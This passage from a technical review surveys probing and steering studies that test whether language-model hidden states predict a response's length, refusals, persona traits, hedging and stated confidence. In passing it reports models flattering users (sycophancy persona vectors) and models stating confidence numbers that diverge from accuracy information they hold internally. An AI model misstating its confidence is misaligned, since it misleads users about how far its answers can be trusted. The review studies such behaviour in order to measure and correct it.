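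| "Answer confidence" | whether the chosen option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | nearly flat after the first few |
| "Factual consistency" | whether the model's stance on a statement matches the truth | CREAK, FEVER | nearly flat after the first few |

The researchers tried to keep the opening words from revealing the trait. In the story task, the model saw a first sentence, such as one about a car named Dependable, and had to add a sentence with a new animal. The researchers dropped the response if the animal appeared in the first two words. In the multiple-choice task, the model had to explain its reasoning before it named an option.

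The last two traits have misleading names, since both labels record correctness, not tone. The chat prompts for "factual consistency" instructed the model to say it was unsure if it did not support a statement, so the responses varied in how certain they sounded, but the label does not record that variation.

### What the probes could predict

In Dong and colleagues' charts, the predicted lengths and step counts for chat models rose roughly in line with the true values, while the correlations for base models were positive but weaker. For the other four traits, probes on both kinds of model beat random guessing, which is right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for each of the two correctness traits. The researchers compared model sizes only for length and the animal in the story. Within each model family, larger models gave better predictions of both, but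 a larger model from one family did not necessarily beat a smaller one from another.

The probes also worked on prompts from a different source. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still predicted the number of steps on MATH, another set, though less accurately. Probes for the four category traits also did better than guessing. So the probes had learned more than the quirks of one dataset, but they could still have relied on cues that both datasets share, such as longer problems needing more steps. The comparison with prompt text addresses this possibility.

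The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported scores are for the best combination of layer and probe width, and the paper does not specify whether that combination was chosen on the validation set or the test set. For a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3-8B, the 11 widths give 352 combinations, so choosing the best one on the test set could inflate the scores. Choosing on the validation set is standard and would avoid most of this inflation.

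The other detail, which may matter more, is in the appendix. The researchers enlarged the datasets by cutting responses off partway through, saving the hidden state at the cut and computing a new label. They kept all versions of a response in the same split, so none leaked from training into testing, but it is unclear from the paper whether the test scores include these states. A state taken after "Step 5:" can contain information about five steps that the model has already begun or finished, so predicting the number left is much easier than it was at the end of the prompt. In a separate analysis by position, accuracy was high at the start of responses for animals and answer correctness, which is some reassurance about those two traits, but the analysis did not cover length.

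### Refusals, broken formats and stated confidence

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) avoided the problem of using states from partway through the response by training simpler probes, linear classifiers, on the last input token only. They mainly used layer 18 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a relative depth of 0.56.

Their probes make a prediction only when its probability is above a threshold. The researchers use a held-out set of prompts to find the lowest threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions are right. If that threshold is 0.95, the probe predicts a refusal at a probability of 0.97 and makes no prediction at 0.70. Each result therefore includes both the share of cases on which the probe makes a prediction and its accuracy on those cases.

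Refusals were the easiest behaviour to predict. The probe made predictions for over 83% of prompts on WildJailbreak, a mix of malicious and harmless requests, and for over 44% and over 15% on two sets of questions that included unanswerable ones. Accuracy was above 90% on all three datasets. Much of this success probably reflects the content of the request, since a malicious prompt usually gets a refusal.

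Ashok and May also studied formatting, which is closer to style. They told the model to answer in exactly three bullet points or in JSON, a structured data format, and predicted whether it would fail to comply. Failures were easier to predict for bullet points than for JSON. For JSON, the probe made predictions on at least 8% of the prompts in two datasets and on none in the third, and its lowest accuracy was 84%, below the 90% target.

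They also had the model label each answer "confident" or "unsure" and used a probe to try to predict the label. The probe made predictions for only around 4% of test questions, so its high accuracy on those is little evidence of how well it would do on the rest. The label is a crude measure of epistemic tone compared with the hedging directions that other researchers have looked for.

Ashok and May's result on correctness conflicts with Dong and colleagues'. Ashok and May tried to predict which multiple-choice questions the model would get wrong and did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues predicted the same thing with some success, and both studies used the MedMCQA and ARC datasets. The difference could come from the curved boundaries of the larger probe, the search over layers, or the use of states from partway through the response. Ashok and May also cut every question down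 to two options, so a weak model would be right by chance more often, which no probe could predict. Without an experiment that changes one of these factors at a time, the claim that hidden states predict correctness can be made only for particular set-ups.

### Different traits peak at different depths

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, length and step count were hard to predict from early layers, easiest from middle layers and somewhat harder from the last ones. Prediction accuracy for animals and answer options peaked in later layers, in some cases after a sudden rise. The two correctness traits were about equally predictable from any layer after the first few.

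This only partly supports the idea that middle and late layers predict how a model will write. Middle layers predict length better than late ones do. Late layers predict word choice best, but in these tasks word choice reflects content rather than style. Ashok and May found that early layers generally did poorly, while whether middle or late layers did better varied with the task and dataset.

In *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, probes also had little success predicting response length from early layers, but they improved sharply at around layer 10. They used the state at the first generated token, so the model had already written one token. If the prompt asked for a particular length, the probes could also have succeeded by detecting that request.

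These traits become predictable over successive layers, which could happen whether they come from learned computation or from simple statistical correlations. Dong and colleagues argue that this pattern rules out simple correlations. But a probe for the prompt's topic would also fail in early layers and improve with depth, as attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and topic may well correlate with length.

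The paper also infers a hierarchy of complexity from the width that each probe needed. Accuracy levelled off at about 8 intermediate numbers for the correctness traits, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for animals and options. These differences may partly reflect the number of classes, since the correctness traits have two while animals and options have four or five, and separating more classes generally takes a larger probe.

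### Length during the response

A prediction made from the prompt may become outdated as the model writes. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tests this by comparing two probes. One predicts the total length from the last prompt token, then counts down by one at each step. If it predicts 210 tokens for a 200-token answer, its estimate stays 10 tokens too high until the end. The other probe uses the current hidden state at every token to predict how many tokens remain.

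The second probe's estimate jumps upward when the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often introduces a correction. This makes sense because retracting a step usually means more text will follow. The jump also suggests that the final length was not fully settled, or at least not fully readable, at the end of the prompt. For answers with such corrections, a single early reading probably misses much of what determines their length.

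Dong and colleagues found that probes predicting animals and answer correctness were accurate at the start of a response, less accurate in the middle and more accurate again towards the end. They interpret this as a plan for the whole answer, then word-by-word writing, then a return of the plan as the context fills in. The training data alone could also produce the dip. The appendix describes cutting responses off several tokens before the revealing word. If most cuts fell there, the probes were trained on many states from the start and near the end of responses but few from the middle.

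When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes. The rank correlation between estimated and actual length was near zero for base models and only slightly better for most chat models. A poor sense of what counts as a token can't fully explain this, because consistently overestimating or underestimating length would not lower a rank correlation. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on many labelled examples of each model's answers. The estimates also came from a separate run with a different prompt, so each model was in effect predicting the answer it would have given without the request for an estimate. The gap shows that prompting is a poor way to extract this information, but it is weaker evidence that the models have a plan they cannot report.

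### Persona vectors

Tone and persona are harder to label than length. A common approach is to build a direction for each trait from exaggerated examples. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version that starts with the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery). The pipeline generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then compares the hidden states during the two sets of responses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, averages the hidden states over all the tokens of each response. The persona vector, v, is the mean for responses with the trait minus the mean for responses without it, so it comes entirely from text that the model has already written.

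It can then serve for prediction. Take the hidden state a at the last prompt token and compute how far it extends along v:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. If v is (3, 4) and a is (2, 1), then s is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. The model then writes its response, a judge model scores it for the trait, and the researcher checks whether prompts with a higher s get higher scores. This test is stricter in one respect than the usual probing test, because the direction comes from response tokens and is not fitted to the prompt states.

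Anthropic tested this kind of prediction on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combining various user questions with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Prompts that activated the trait's vector more strongly before the response began tended to produce responses with more of the trait. The traits tested were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which concern what a response says at least as much as how it says it. Anthropic also built vectors for politeness, humor, apathy and optimism, which are closer to tone, but the announcement's evidence on prediction does not cover them.

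The wide range of system prompts makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Suppose one system prompt discourages flattery and another encourages it, and each is used with four questions. Under the discouraging prompt, the four responses cover every combination of s = 1 or 3 with a judge's score of 0 or 20. Under the encouraging prompt, they cover every combination of s = 11 or 13 with a score of 80 or 100. The correlation over all eight cases is 0.95, but within each system prompt it is exactly 0. The direction distinguishes the two system prompts but does not predict how responses to different questions under the same prompt will differ. Only the correlation within a system prompt can show whether a direction predicts those differences.

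*Neural Transparency* (2025) shows how the method can end up measuring the prompt instead of predicting the response. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the system prompt, before the user has asked anything. For each trait, a language model wrote five system prompts at each of five intended levels, and the researchers fitted the projections to those levels without using any responses. A good fit therefore means that the hidden state reflects the strength of the instruction, but it doesn't show whether the model follows the instruction.

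The way the vectors are built also favours large contrasts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built vectors for character traits including "dramatic" and "acerbic", starting from a list of 240. A judge scored each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept a trait if enough pairs of opposing prompts produced scores at least 50 points apart. This is a reasonable way to get a clean direction, but users rarely ask a chatbot to be as acerbic as possible, and a direction that separates scores of 20 and 80 may be too coarse to separate 40 and 50.

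### Many responses to one prompt

Holding the system prompt fixed prevents differences between system prompts from raising the correlation. If the researcher holds the entire prompt fixed, the state at its end is the same for every response, so it cannot predict any difference between them.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, sampled 30 responses to a single prompt, with settings that encouraged variety. They averaged each response's hidden states at the second-to-last layer and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the 30 averages varied most. To name a direction, they added it to the hidden states during one new response, subtracted it during another, and had a Llama model describe in one word how the two responses differed, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

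The study averages hidden states over only the generated tokens, including the last one, so it detects style in text that has already been written rather than predicting it beforehand. It also does not show that late layers are best, because it does not compare layers.

In Mallavarapu and Gu's study, eight people listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. Of the directions found in Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states, 72.8% matched a request, compared with 38.4% of those found by analysing the text of the responses with a separate sentence encoder. The text-based directions mostly captured length and shared vocabulary. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the hidden-state directions matched, slightly below the 38.4% text-based figure, and the leading directions mostly reflected formatting and structure. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not control for length, word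 variety or bullet points, so some of the directions that matched requests may also reflect these simpler features.

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) also studies tone using hidden states taken after the response is written. Bedoui and colleagues rewrote the same concern in several framings, such as formal documentation or a matter of institutional responsibility, and classified how far each response read emotions or problems into it. Probes on the hidden state at the last generated token reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.72 to 0.83 on a framing withheld from training.

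Random sampling therefore puts a ceiling on prediction. For any numerical feature of style,

total variance = variance between the prompts' averages + average variance within a prompt

and a state at the end of the prompt can explain at most the first part. Suppose half the prompts get answers averaging 100 tokens and half get answers averaging 300, and the lengths of repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 100. The two parts are then equal at 10,000, so even a perfect probe explains half the variance, a correlation of about 0.71. Dong and colleagues avoid this ceiling by decoding greedily, which leaves no variation within a prompt. They suggest that work on sampled answers could predict the average over, say, ten responses, or the whole distribution. For a chatbot that samples its replies, scores from greedy decoding may be too optimistic.

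### Eight tokens ahead

Dong and colleagues call their finding "response planning", a name that suggests the hidden state holds some outline of the answer. If so, a probe might also recover a few of the coming words. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this on ordinary text by letting models continue passages from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. For each layer and each number of steps ahead, they trained a linear probe to predict the token at that distance. They counted a prediction as correct if the real token was among the probe's top five.

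Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it was no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies, at any layer in any of the three models. The probes had little training data for their size. A linear map from the 5,120 entries of a Qwen3-32B hidden state to the model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens has about 778 million weights, while 1,000 training passages of roughly 100 tokens supply about 100,000 examples. A larger training set might reveal a weak signal at eight tokens, but these probes would probably have detected a strong one.

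Other methods produce similar results. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds limited foresight over the next eight tokens of step-by-step reasoning. Hidden states at the start of the reasoning predicted its length in a task called Parity, where that length is typically proportional to the input's, but gave no precise estimate for common-sense questions. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that foresight falls drastically with distance in a task where models generated random samples. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used no supervised probes. They compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes from before the output carry about those from later text. The early states retained information about distant tokens when the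 task demanded a longer horizon, but the information was concentrated near the next token when local syntax was enough.

These failures are compatible with success at predicting length or tone, because a global trait adds up many small tendencies. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a formal reply are contractions, against 8% in a casual one. Half the replies are formal, each has 200 tokens, and the contractions occur independently. A probe that knows only whether the reply will be formal can do the following:

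| What the probe predicts | Formal reply | Casual reply | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the eighth token is a contraction | 2% chance | 8% chance | 0.14 |
| number of contractions in the reply | 4 on average | 16 on average | 0.89 |

Knowing something about a reply that affects its rate of contractions helps very little in predicting any one token, but it helps a lot in predicting the total number of contractions. Over 200 tokens, the random variation largely cancels out, while the difference in rates accumulates. The probe can also predict the total without predicting where each contraction will fall. To predict the eighth token exactly, it would have to get both the word and its position right, and one extra adjective earlier in the sentence can shift everything after it.

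Single words can still be predictable if the prompt narrows the options. In Dong and colleagues' story task, the probe only had to predict which of four animals would appear somewhere in the story. Rhyme also narrows the options. Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. A probe on the line break between the two lines predicted that word, on average eight tokens ahead, far better than the probe for ordinary text predicted words at the same distance.

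In larger models, the state at the line break had more information about the rhyme than the state at the next position did. In the Gemma-3 family, the largest gap in accuracy between the two positions grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Ma and Rui therefore think models do some specialised processing at the line break, rather than just copying the sound of "fright" from the line before. However, intervention experiments indicated that only the largest Gemma model relied on the state at the line break when writing the rhyme.

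A request for a formal letter constrains the reply much as the word "fright" constrains a rhyme. It leaves the individual words open but changes how often contractions appear throughout the letter. A probe that detects the request in the prompt can therefore predict the letter's register even if the model hasn't planned any of its sentences.

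## Hedging and confident wording as directions in hidden-state space

How much an answer hedges depends mostly on the question, and users rarely ask a chatbot to sound unsure. A probe that predicts hedging therefore usually can't rely on an explicit request for it, which makes epistemic tone a useful test case. It is probably also the feature of style that researchers have studied most closely. Ji and colleagues found a direction that separates questions a model will answer confidently from questions it will answer with doubt. Moving hidden states along this direction changes how doubtful the answers sound. However, the doubtful end of their scale seems to consist mostly of refusals, and predicted tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

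### Scoring how unsure an answer sounds

Ji and colleagues put factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA to the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. To label the questions, they told each model to answer in at most one sentence and to hedge if it was uncertain. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then rated how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. Verbal uncertainty is 1 minus that rating.

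The judge's instructions included four scored answers to a question about when a character in the TV series *Criminal Minds* becomes a profiler:

| Answer, in summary | Decisiveness | Verbal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" it is season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "I'm not really sure", "I think" it "may be" season 6, episode 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| season 6, either the first or the second episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
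| "I don't know" | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The answer that names two episodes contains no hedge words, yet it counts as less decisive than the one with three hedge words. The score therefore reflects an answer's precision as well as its wording. Four of the researchers also rated 50 answers, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the judge's. That is good agreement, but the researchers' instructions included three of the judge's four examples, so they had learned much the same scale.

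Counting words such as "likely" would measure tone without a judge. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* found that accuracy shifts between answers that use the same word. Those shifts would matter little for measuring tone, but they would make the word a noisy label for the chance that an answer is right.

A model may also hedge in one answer to a question and not in the next, which limits prediction just as random variation in length does. Ji and colleagues raise this limit by averaging the scores of several answers. If half the variance between single answers is random, averaging ten answers raises the highest possible correlation from 0.71 to 0.95.

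### The verbal uncertainty feature

The researchers sorted questions by verbal uncertainty and took the two extremes. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer, and computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer:

r = (μ_uncertain − μ_certain) / ‖μ_uncertain − μ_certain‖

Dividing each layer's direction by its length gives it a length of 1. The paper calls r the verbal uncertainty feature. The method is similar to the one for persona vectors, except that the hidden states come from questions instead of finished responses.

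When the researchers plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, the two groups separated along a straight line from the middle layers onwards in all three models. Directions computed from different datasets also had high cosine similarity from the middle layers onwards. The researchers therefore chose layers 15 to 31 in the 32-layer Llama and Mistral models and layers 16 to 27 in the 28-layer Qwen model.

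For their correction experiments, Ji and colleagues required a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9 for one group of questions and at most 0.05 for the other. Using only these extremes makes the groups easier to separate, but it also affects what the direction represents. In the judge's examples, even an answer with three hedges scores only 0.4, so a question can probably reach 0.9 only if the model refuses to answer it almost every time. An answer such as "maybe Bournemouth" would fall in neither group. The direction therefore contrasts refusing with asserting, with hedging somewhere in between.

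The two groups also contain different questions. Models tend to refuse questions about obscure people and places, so the direction may partly represent how familiar the subject is. The results are similar across the three datasets, so a narrow topic probably doesn't explain them, but all three datasets include obscure subjects. Paired examples would help separate hedging from familiarity. However, a hedged and an unhedged answer to the same prompt share the same hidden state at the end of the prompt, so pairing would require changing the prompt or using hidden states from the answer.

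### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test the direction's effect, the researchers added it to the hidden state of every token at the chosen layers while the model wrote:

h → h + αr

Positive values of α made answers sound less certain, and negative values more certain, for all three models and all three datasets. The effect grew with the size of α. A direction taken from TriviaQA also changed the tone of answers on the other two datasets.

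One of their examples asks which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East. The unsteered model answered correctly that it was the Harlem River. As the researchers increased α, the answer changed:

| α | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | names the Harlem River |
| 0.14 | says it is uncertain, then names the Harlem River |
| 0.70 | says it is not certain, then names the Harlem River |
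| 1.4 | says it cannot verify the name, and gives none |

At strengths up to 0.70, mainly the wording changes, and the answer is still right. At 1.4, the output no longer contains the answer. The same direction can therefore affect style at low strength and content at high strength, which fits with its being derived by contrasting refusals with assertions.

Qwen2.5-7B was much less sensitive than the other two models. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its longer hidden-state vectors, because adding a vector of fixed length changes the direction of a long vector less. For example, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees.

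A language model both chose the questions and judged the results, so the direction might have captured a quirk of that judge. The researchers computed another direction without the judge, by measuring how similar each answer was to a list of phrases such as "My response would be a wild guess". Adding this direction also raised the judge's uncertainty scores, which makes a quirk unlikely. But the list also contains "I simply don't know" and "No idea, sorry", so the check does not separate hedging from refusing.

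### Ten answers to one question

Verbal uncertainty can be compared with semantic uncertainty, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Ji and colleagues computed it from ten answers to each question:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here each p is the share of the ten answers in one group. The calculation for one of their examples, "When did McDonald's sell 1 million burgers?", looks like this:

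| Group | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| declines to give a date | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| gives a date in 1954 or 1955 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| asks which McDonald's is meant | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| describes the chain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| describes its founders | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.0** | **1.42** |

The result depends on the grouping. One of the three dates is in 1954 and the other two are in 1955. Putting 1954 in its own group would raise the entropy to 1.61.

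The entropy of ten answers is at most ln 10, or 2.30, and reaches that value only when all ten differ in meaning. This happened when the researchers asked which famous piece the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains. The model attributed the opera to Verdi in one answer, to Niccolò Jommelli in another and to a "Nikanor Villamil" in a third. Only one of the ten answers correctly named "Flight of the Bumblebee". Several of the wrong answers read like encyclopedia entries, so a user who saw just one would have no sign that the next attempt might name someone else. The wording can stay assertive while the names vary, because the sentence "This opera is by …" has the same form whichever name follows.

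The two measures are only loosely related. The correlations for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.59 on TriviaQA to 0.05 on PopQA. For Mistral they were 0.46 on TriviaQA and 0.15 on PopQA, and for Qwen they were 0.57 and 0.08. They were higher for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, at 0.71 and 0.59.

Part of the near-zero correlation on PopQA comes from how semantic entropy treats refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused in every sample for 31% of PopQA questions, compared with 1.4% on TriviaQA. Ten refusals form a single group, so these questions have an entropy of 0 despite their high verbal uncertainty. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only about 15% of PopQA questions and its correlation was still low.

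### Making confident errors sound less confident

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to tone down answers that sounded surer than their semantic entropy warranted. They steered only answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors. The steering strength depended on the gap between semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty, with a maximum for each model. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its verbal uncertainty was low.

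Confident errors fell by about 30% on average across four models, but an error can stop being confident in two ways. The model can refuse, or it can give the same wrong answer with a hedge. In the original output, wrong answers that sounded unsure but were not refusals were rare, according to Ji and colleagues, so almost every wrong answer started out as a confident one. The reported averages therefore show how much of the net reduction came from each:

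| Model | Confident errors | Reduction from wrong answers no longer given | Reduction from wrong answers now hedged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 6.7 points | 3.4 points | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 11.5 points | 6.3 points | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 5.0 points | 8.5 points | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 64.1% → 62.9% |

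For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, about two thirds of the improvement came from withholding wrong answers, which is a change of content. For Qwen and the larger Llama, more than half came from a change of tone. Random vectors of the same strength also produced part of the reduction, but less than the chosen direction.

The direction carried over well between datasets. With the TriviaQA direction, Llama-3.1-8B made confident errors on 26.2% of NQ-Open questions, the same as with NQ-Open's own direction. On PopQA, the rate was 22.4% with the TriviaQA direction and 21.6% with PopQA's own. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, so these results don't show whether the direction would work on essays or advice.

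The correction also removed some correct answers, partly because semantic entropy can be high for reasons unrelated to the answer. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model correctly named Auroras Encore in all four samples that the researchers print. But details such as the jockey differed between samples, and the question's semantic entropy was 1.83. After steering, the model answered that it had no access to real-time data and could not name the winner.

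### What predicted tone reveals about errors

Ji and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the question, whether verbal uncertainty would be high. The resulting score did not reliably identify wrong answers. With refusals not counted as errors, its AUROC was 0.68 on TriviaQA, 0.51 on NQ-Open and 0.36 on PopQA, compared with 0.5 for chance.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks cases the wrong way round. Questions with higher predicted uncertainty were more likely to get a wrong answer on TriviaQA but less likely to on PopQA. The high refusal rate on PopQA probably explains the reversal, because a tone probe gives a high score to questions that the model will refuse, and a refusal never counts as an error under this definition.

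The paper's main claim about detection is that verbal and semantic uncertainty together identify errors better than semantic uncertainty alone. Refusals may also account for much of this improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding verbal uncertainty raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the model refused fewer than 10% of questions. On PopQA, where it refused 43%, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76. The contrast was larger for Qwen, which gained 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.22 on PopQA. However, Mistral and Qwen also gained 0.04 to 0.06 on NQ-Open, where they refused few questions, so verbal uncertainty probably adds some information beyond predicting refusals.

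Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes every time. When a model was asked what a third divided by a half is, the entropy across ten samples was 0, although none of them reached the correct answer of two thirds. Most of them treated "a third" as 3.

### Confidence as a number

A model can also express confidence as a number, such as "95 out of 100". This is different from hedging, since either can appear without the other. Miao and Ungar (2026) study only the number in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They compare it with the model's accuracy, which they measure by having the model answer each question 50 times.

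One prompt asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. Another asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each prompt. On held-out questions, the best probes for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence and 55% of the variance in how often the model was right.

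The weight vectors of the two probes were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but does not use it when it writes the number.

Finding perpendicular directions for accuracy and confidence is weak evidence that the two signals are separate. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, and perpendicular directions can still carry correlated information, just as height and weight can be plotted on perpendicular axes and still rise together. The researchers therefore looked for up to ten directions for each property. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, while removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. These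 results are better evidence that the signals are largely separate, though the two clearly overlap at some layers.

The result also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used difference-of-means directions instead of probe weights, the cosine similarity between confidence and accuracy rose to 0.26 at layer 21 of 28. When they asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in a single prompt, the similarity was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect". But they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so only the request to solve the problem could have caused the change.

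Steering strongly affected stated confidence. The researchers scaled their confidence direction to the average length of a hidden state, then added between −0.75 and +0.75 times this vector to the hidden states. On a set of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 18 at one end of this range, 45 without steering and 86 at the other. A direction from the maths problems also worked on other datasets, although its effect on Qwen was small. On trivia, for instance, Qwen's average rose from 53 to 64 over the whole range.

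They also used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that stated confidence would match predicted accuracy. For Mistral, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 35 points to 3. This supports the view that accuracy can be read from the hidden states and that stated confidence can be adjusted separately. Neither they nor Ji and colleagues tested whether the direction for numerical confidence is close to the one for hedging, so results about one may not apply to the other.

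### How many dimensions correctness takes

Despite its title, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies only correctness. The researchers gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. They supplied a correct or an incorrect answer with each question and took the hidden state at the answer's last token. The model had already read the answer by then, so the study does not test whether hidden states predict what a model will write.

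Probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. The researchers counted the dimensions involved using partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the label. Performance peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions in every model and then fell. For GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.76 with three dimensions and 0.62 with 32. The extra dimensions mostly added noise, given the limited number of labelled answers. A single dimension came within 0.07 AUROC of the peak in all 11 models, so most of the signal lies along one direction.

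For five of the models, Cho and colleagues also swapped parts of the hidden state between correct and incorrect answers to see how many dimensions it took to flip the predicted label. The method worked best with one to five dimensions.

A model can repeat a popular misconception every time, so semantic entropy does poorly on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.55 to 0.60 in the four models compared, while the probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three more ordinary datasets, the probability that the model assigned to an answer being true worked about as well as the hidden states. Hidden states may therefore be most useful when a model is consistently wrong, which is also when its tone is least likely to reveal the error.

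Unlike the verbal uncertainty feature, the correctness direction did not carry over between datasets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets, although training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters. The comparison slightly favours the verbal uncertainty feature, because the datasets Cho and colleagues used to test correctness differ more in format than the three sets of short questions used to test verbal uncertainty.

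Steering Qwen2-7B along the correctness direction moved its error rate from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. A model's stated confidence appears much easier to change than its accuracy, although the scales for the two are not directly comparable.

### The layers compared

The three studies name overlapping layers, but they chose them for different purposes:

| Study and property | Hidden state | Layers | Relative depth |
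|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, hedging direction, Llama and Mistral | last question token | 15–31 of 32 | 0.47–0.97 |
| Ji and colleagues, hedging direction, Qwen | last question token | 16–27 of 28 | 0.57–0.96 |
| Ji and colleagues, regression probes for hedging, Llama | last question token | 5–20 or 10–20 of 32 | 0.16–0.63 |
| Miao and Ungar, steering of stated confidence | tokens of the answer | 21 of 28, 24 of 32 and 27 of 32 | 0.75–0.84 |
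| Cho and colleagues, correctness, models of at least 1 billion parameters | last token of a supplied answer | one layer per model | 0.46–0.75 |

The hedging direction and the regression probes concern the same property at the same token, but the researchers used middle and late layers to steer it and early and middle layers to predict it. They chose the steering layers because directions from different datasets agreed there, and the probe layers because predictions were best there. Hedging therefore seems to be predictable by the middle of the network, and the evidence doesn't show that late layers predict it better.

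### Hedging in the prompt

Uncertain wording can also appear in the input. If a doctor writes in a note that a scan "may be consistent with" pneumonia, a hidden state taken after the note will reflect that doubt whatever the model writes next. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (2025) compares the hidden states of clinical statements with and without such wording, and reports that the difference grows in deeper layers. This result concerns the tone of existing text and does not show that the model's answer will be hedged too.

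A direction that appears to predict the tone of the output may instead represent an instruction in the prompt. Ji and colleagues largely avoided this problem by putting the same instruction to hedge before every question, so it cancelled out when they subtracted one group's mean from the other's. Miao and Ungar, however, added different notes to the same question to get a wide range of confidence ratings. One note told the model to assume it was probably wrong and to give ratings below 20 for most problems, and another told it to trust its reasoning. They then subtracted the hidden states that led to low ratings from those that led to high ones. They argue that comparing ratings of the same question controls for how the prompt is framed, but the notes differ between the two groups. The direction could therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious, which is already visible in the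 text of the prompt.

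## Whether the hidden state predicts better than the prompt's text

If a user asks a chatbot for a haiku, the answer will be short. A classifier can predict this from the word "haiku" in the prompt, without access to the model. A probe therefore has to outperform a classifier that gets only the prompt's text, and doing so means little if that classifier is poor.

### Why the hidden state cannot contain more than the prompt

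Let x be a prompt, h the hidden state at its end, and y the style of the response, say short or long. The mutual information between x and y is

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

Here H(y) is the entropy of y, which measures how uncertain the style is, and H(y | x) is the average uncertainty that remains given the prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for haikus and always get short answers, while the other half ask for essays and always get long ones. Then H(y) is 1 bit and H(y | x) is 0, so the prompt provides 1 bit of information about length.

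The chain rule splits the information that x and h together provide about y in two ways:

I(x, h; y) = I(x; y) + I(h; y | x)

I(x, h; y) = I(h; y) + I(x; y | h)

The term I(h; y | x) is 0, because a model with fixed weights computes h from x alone. The term I(x; y | h) can't be negative. Therefore

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

The inequality holds at every layer and for models of any size. The hidden state may well contain less information than the prompt, since the model also attends to earlier positions as it writes, and some details that affect the answer may be available only at those positions.

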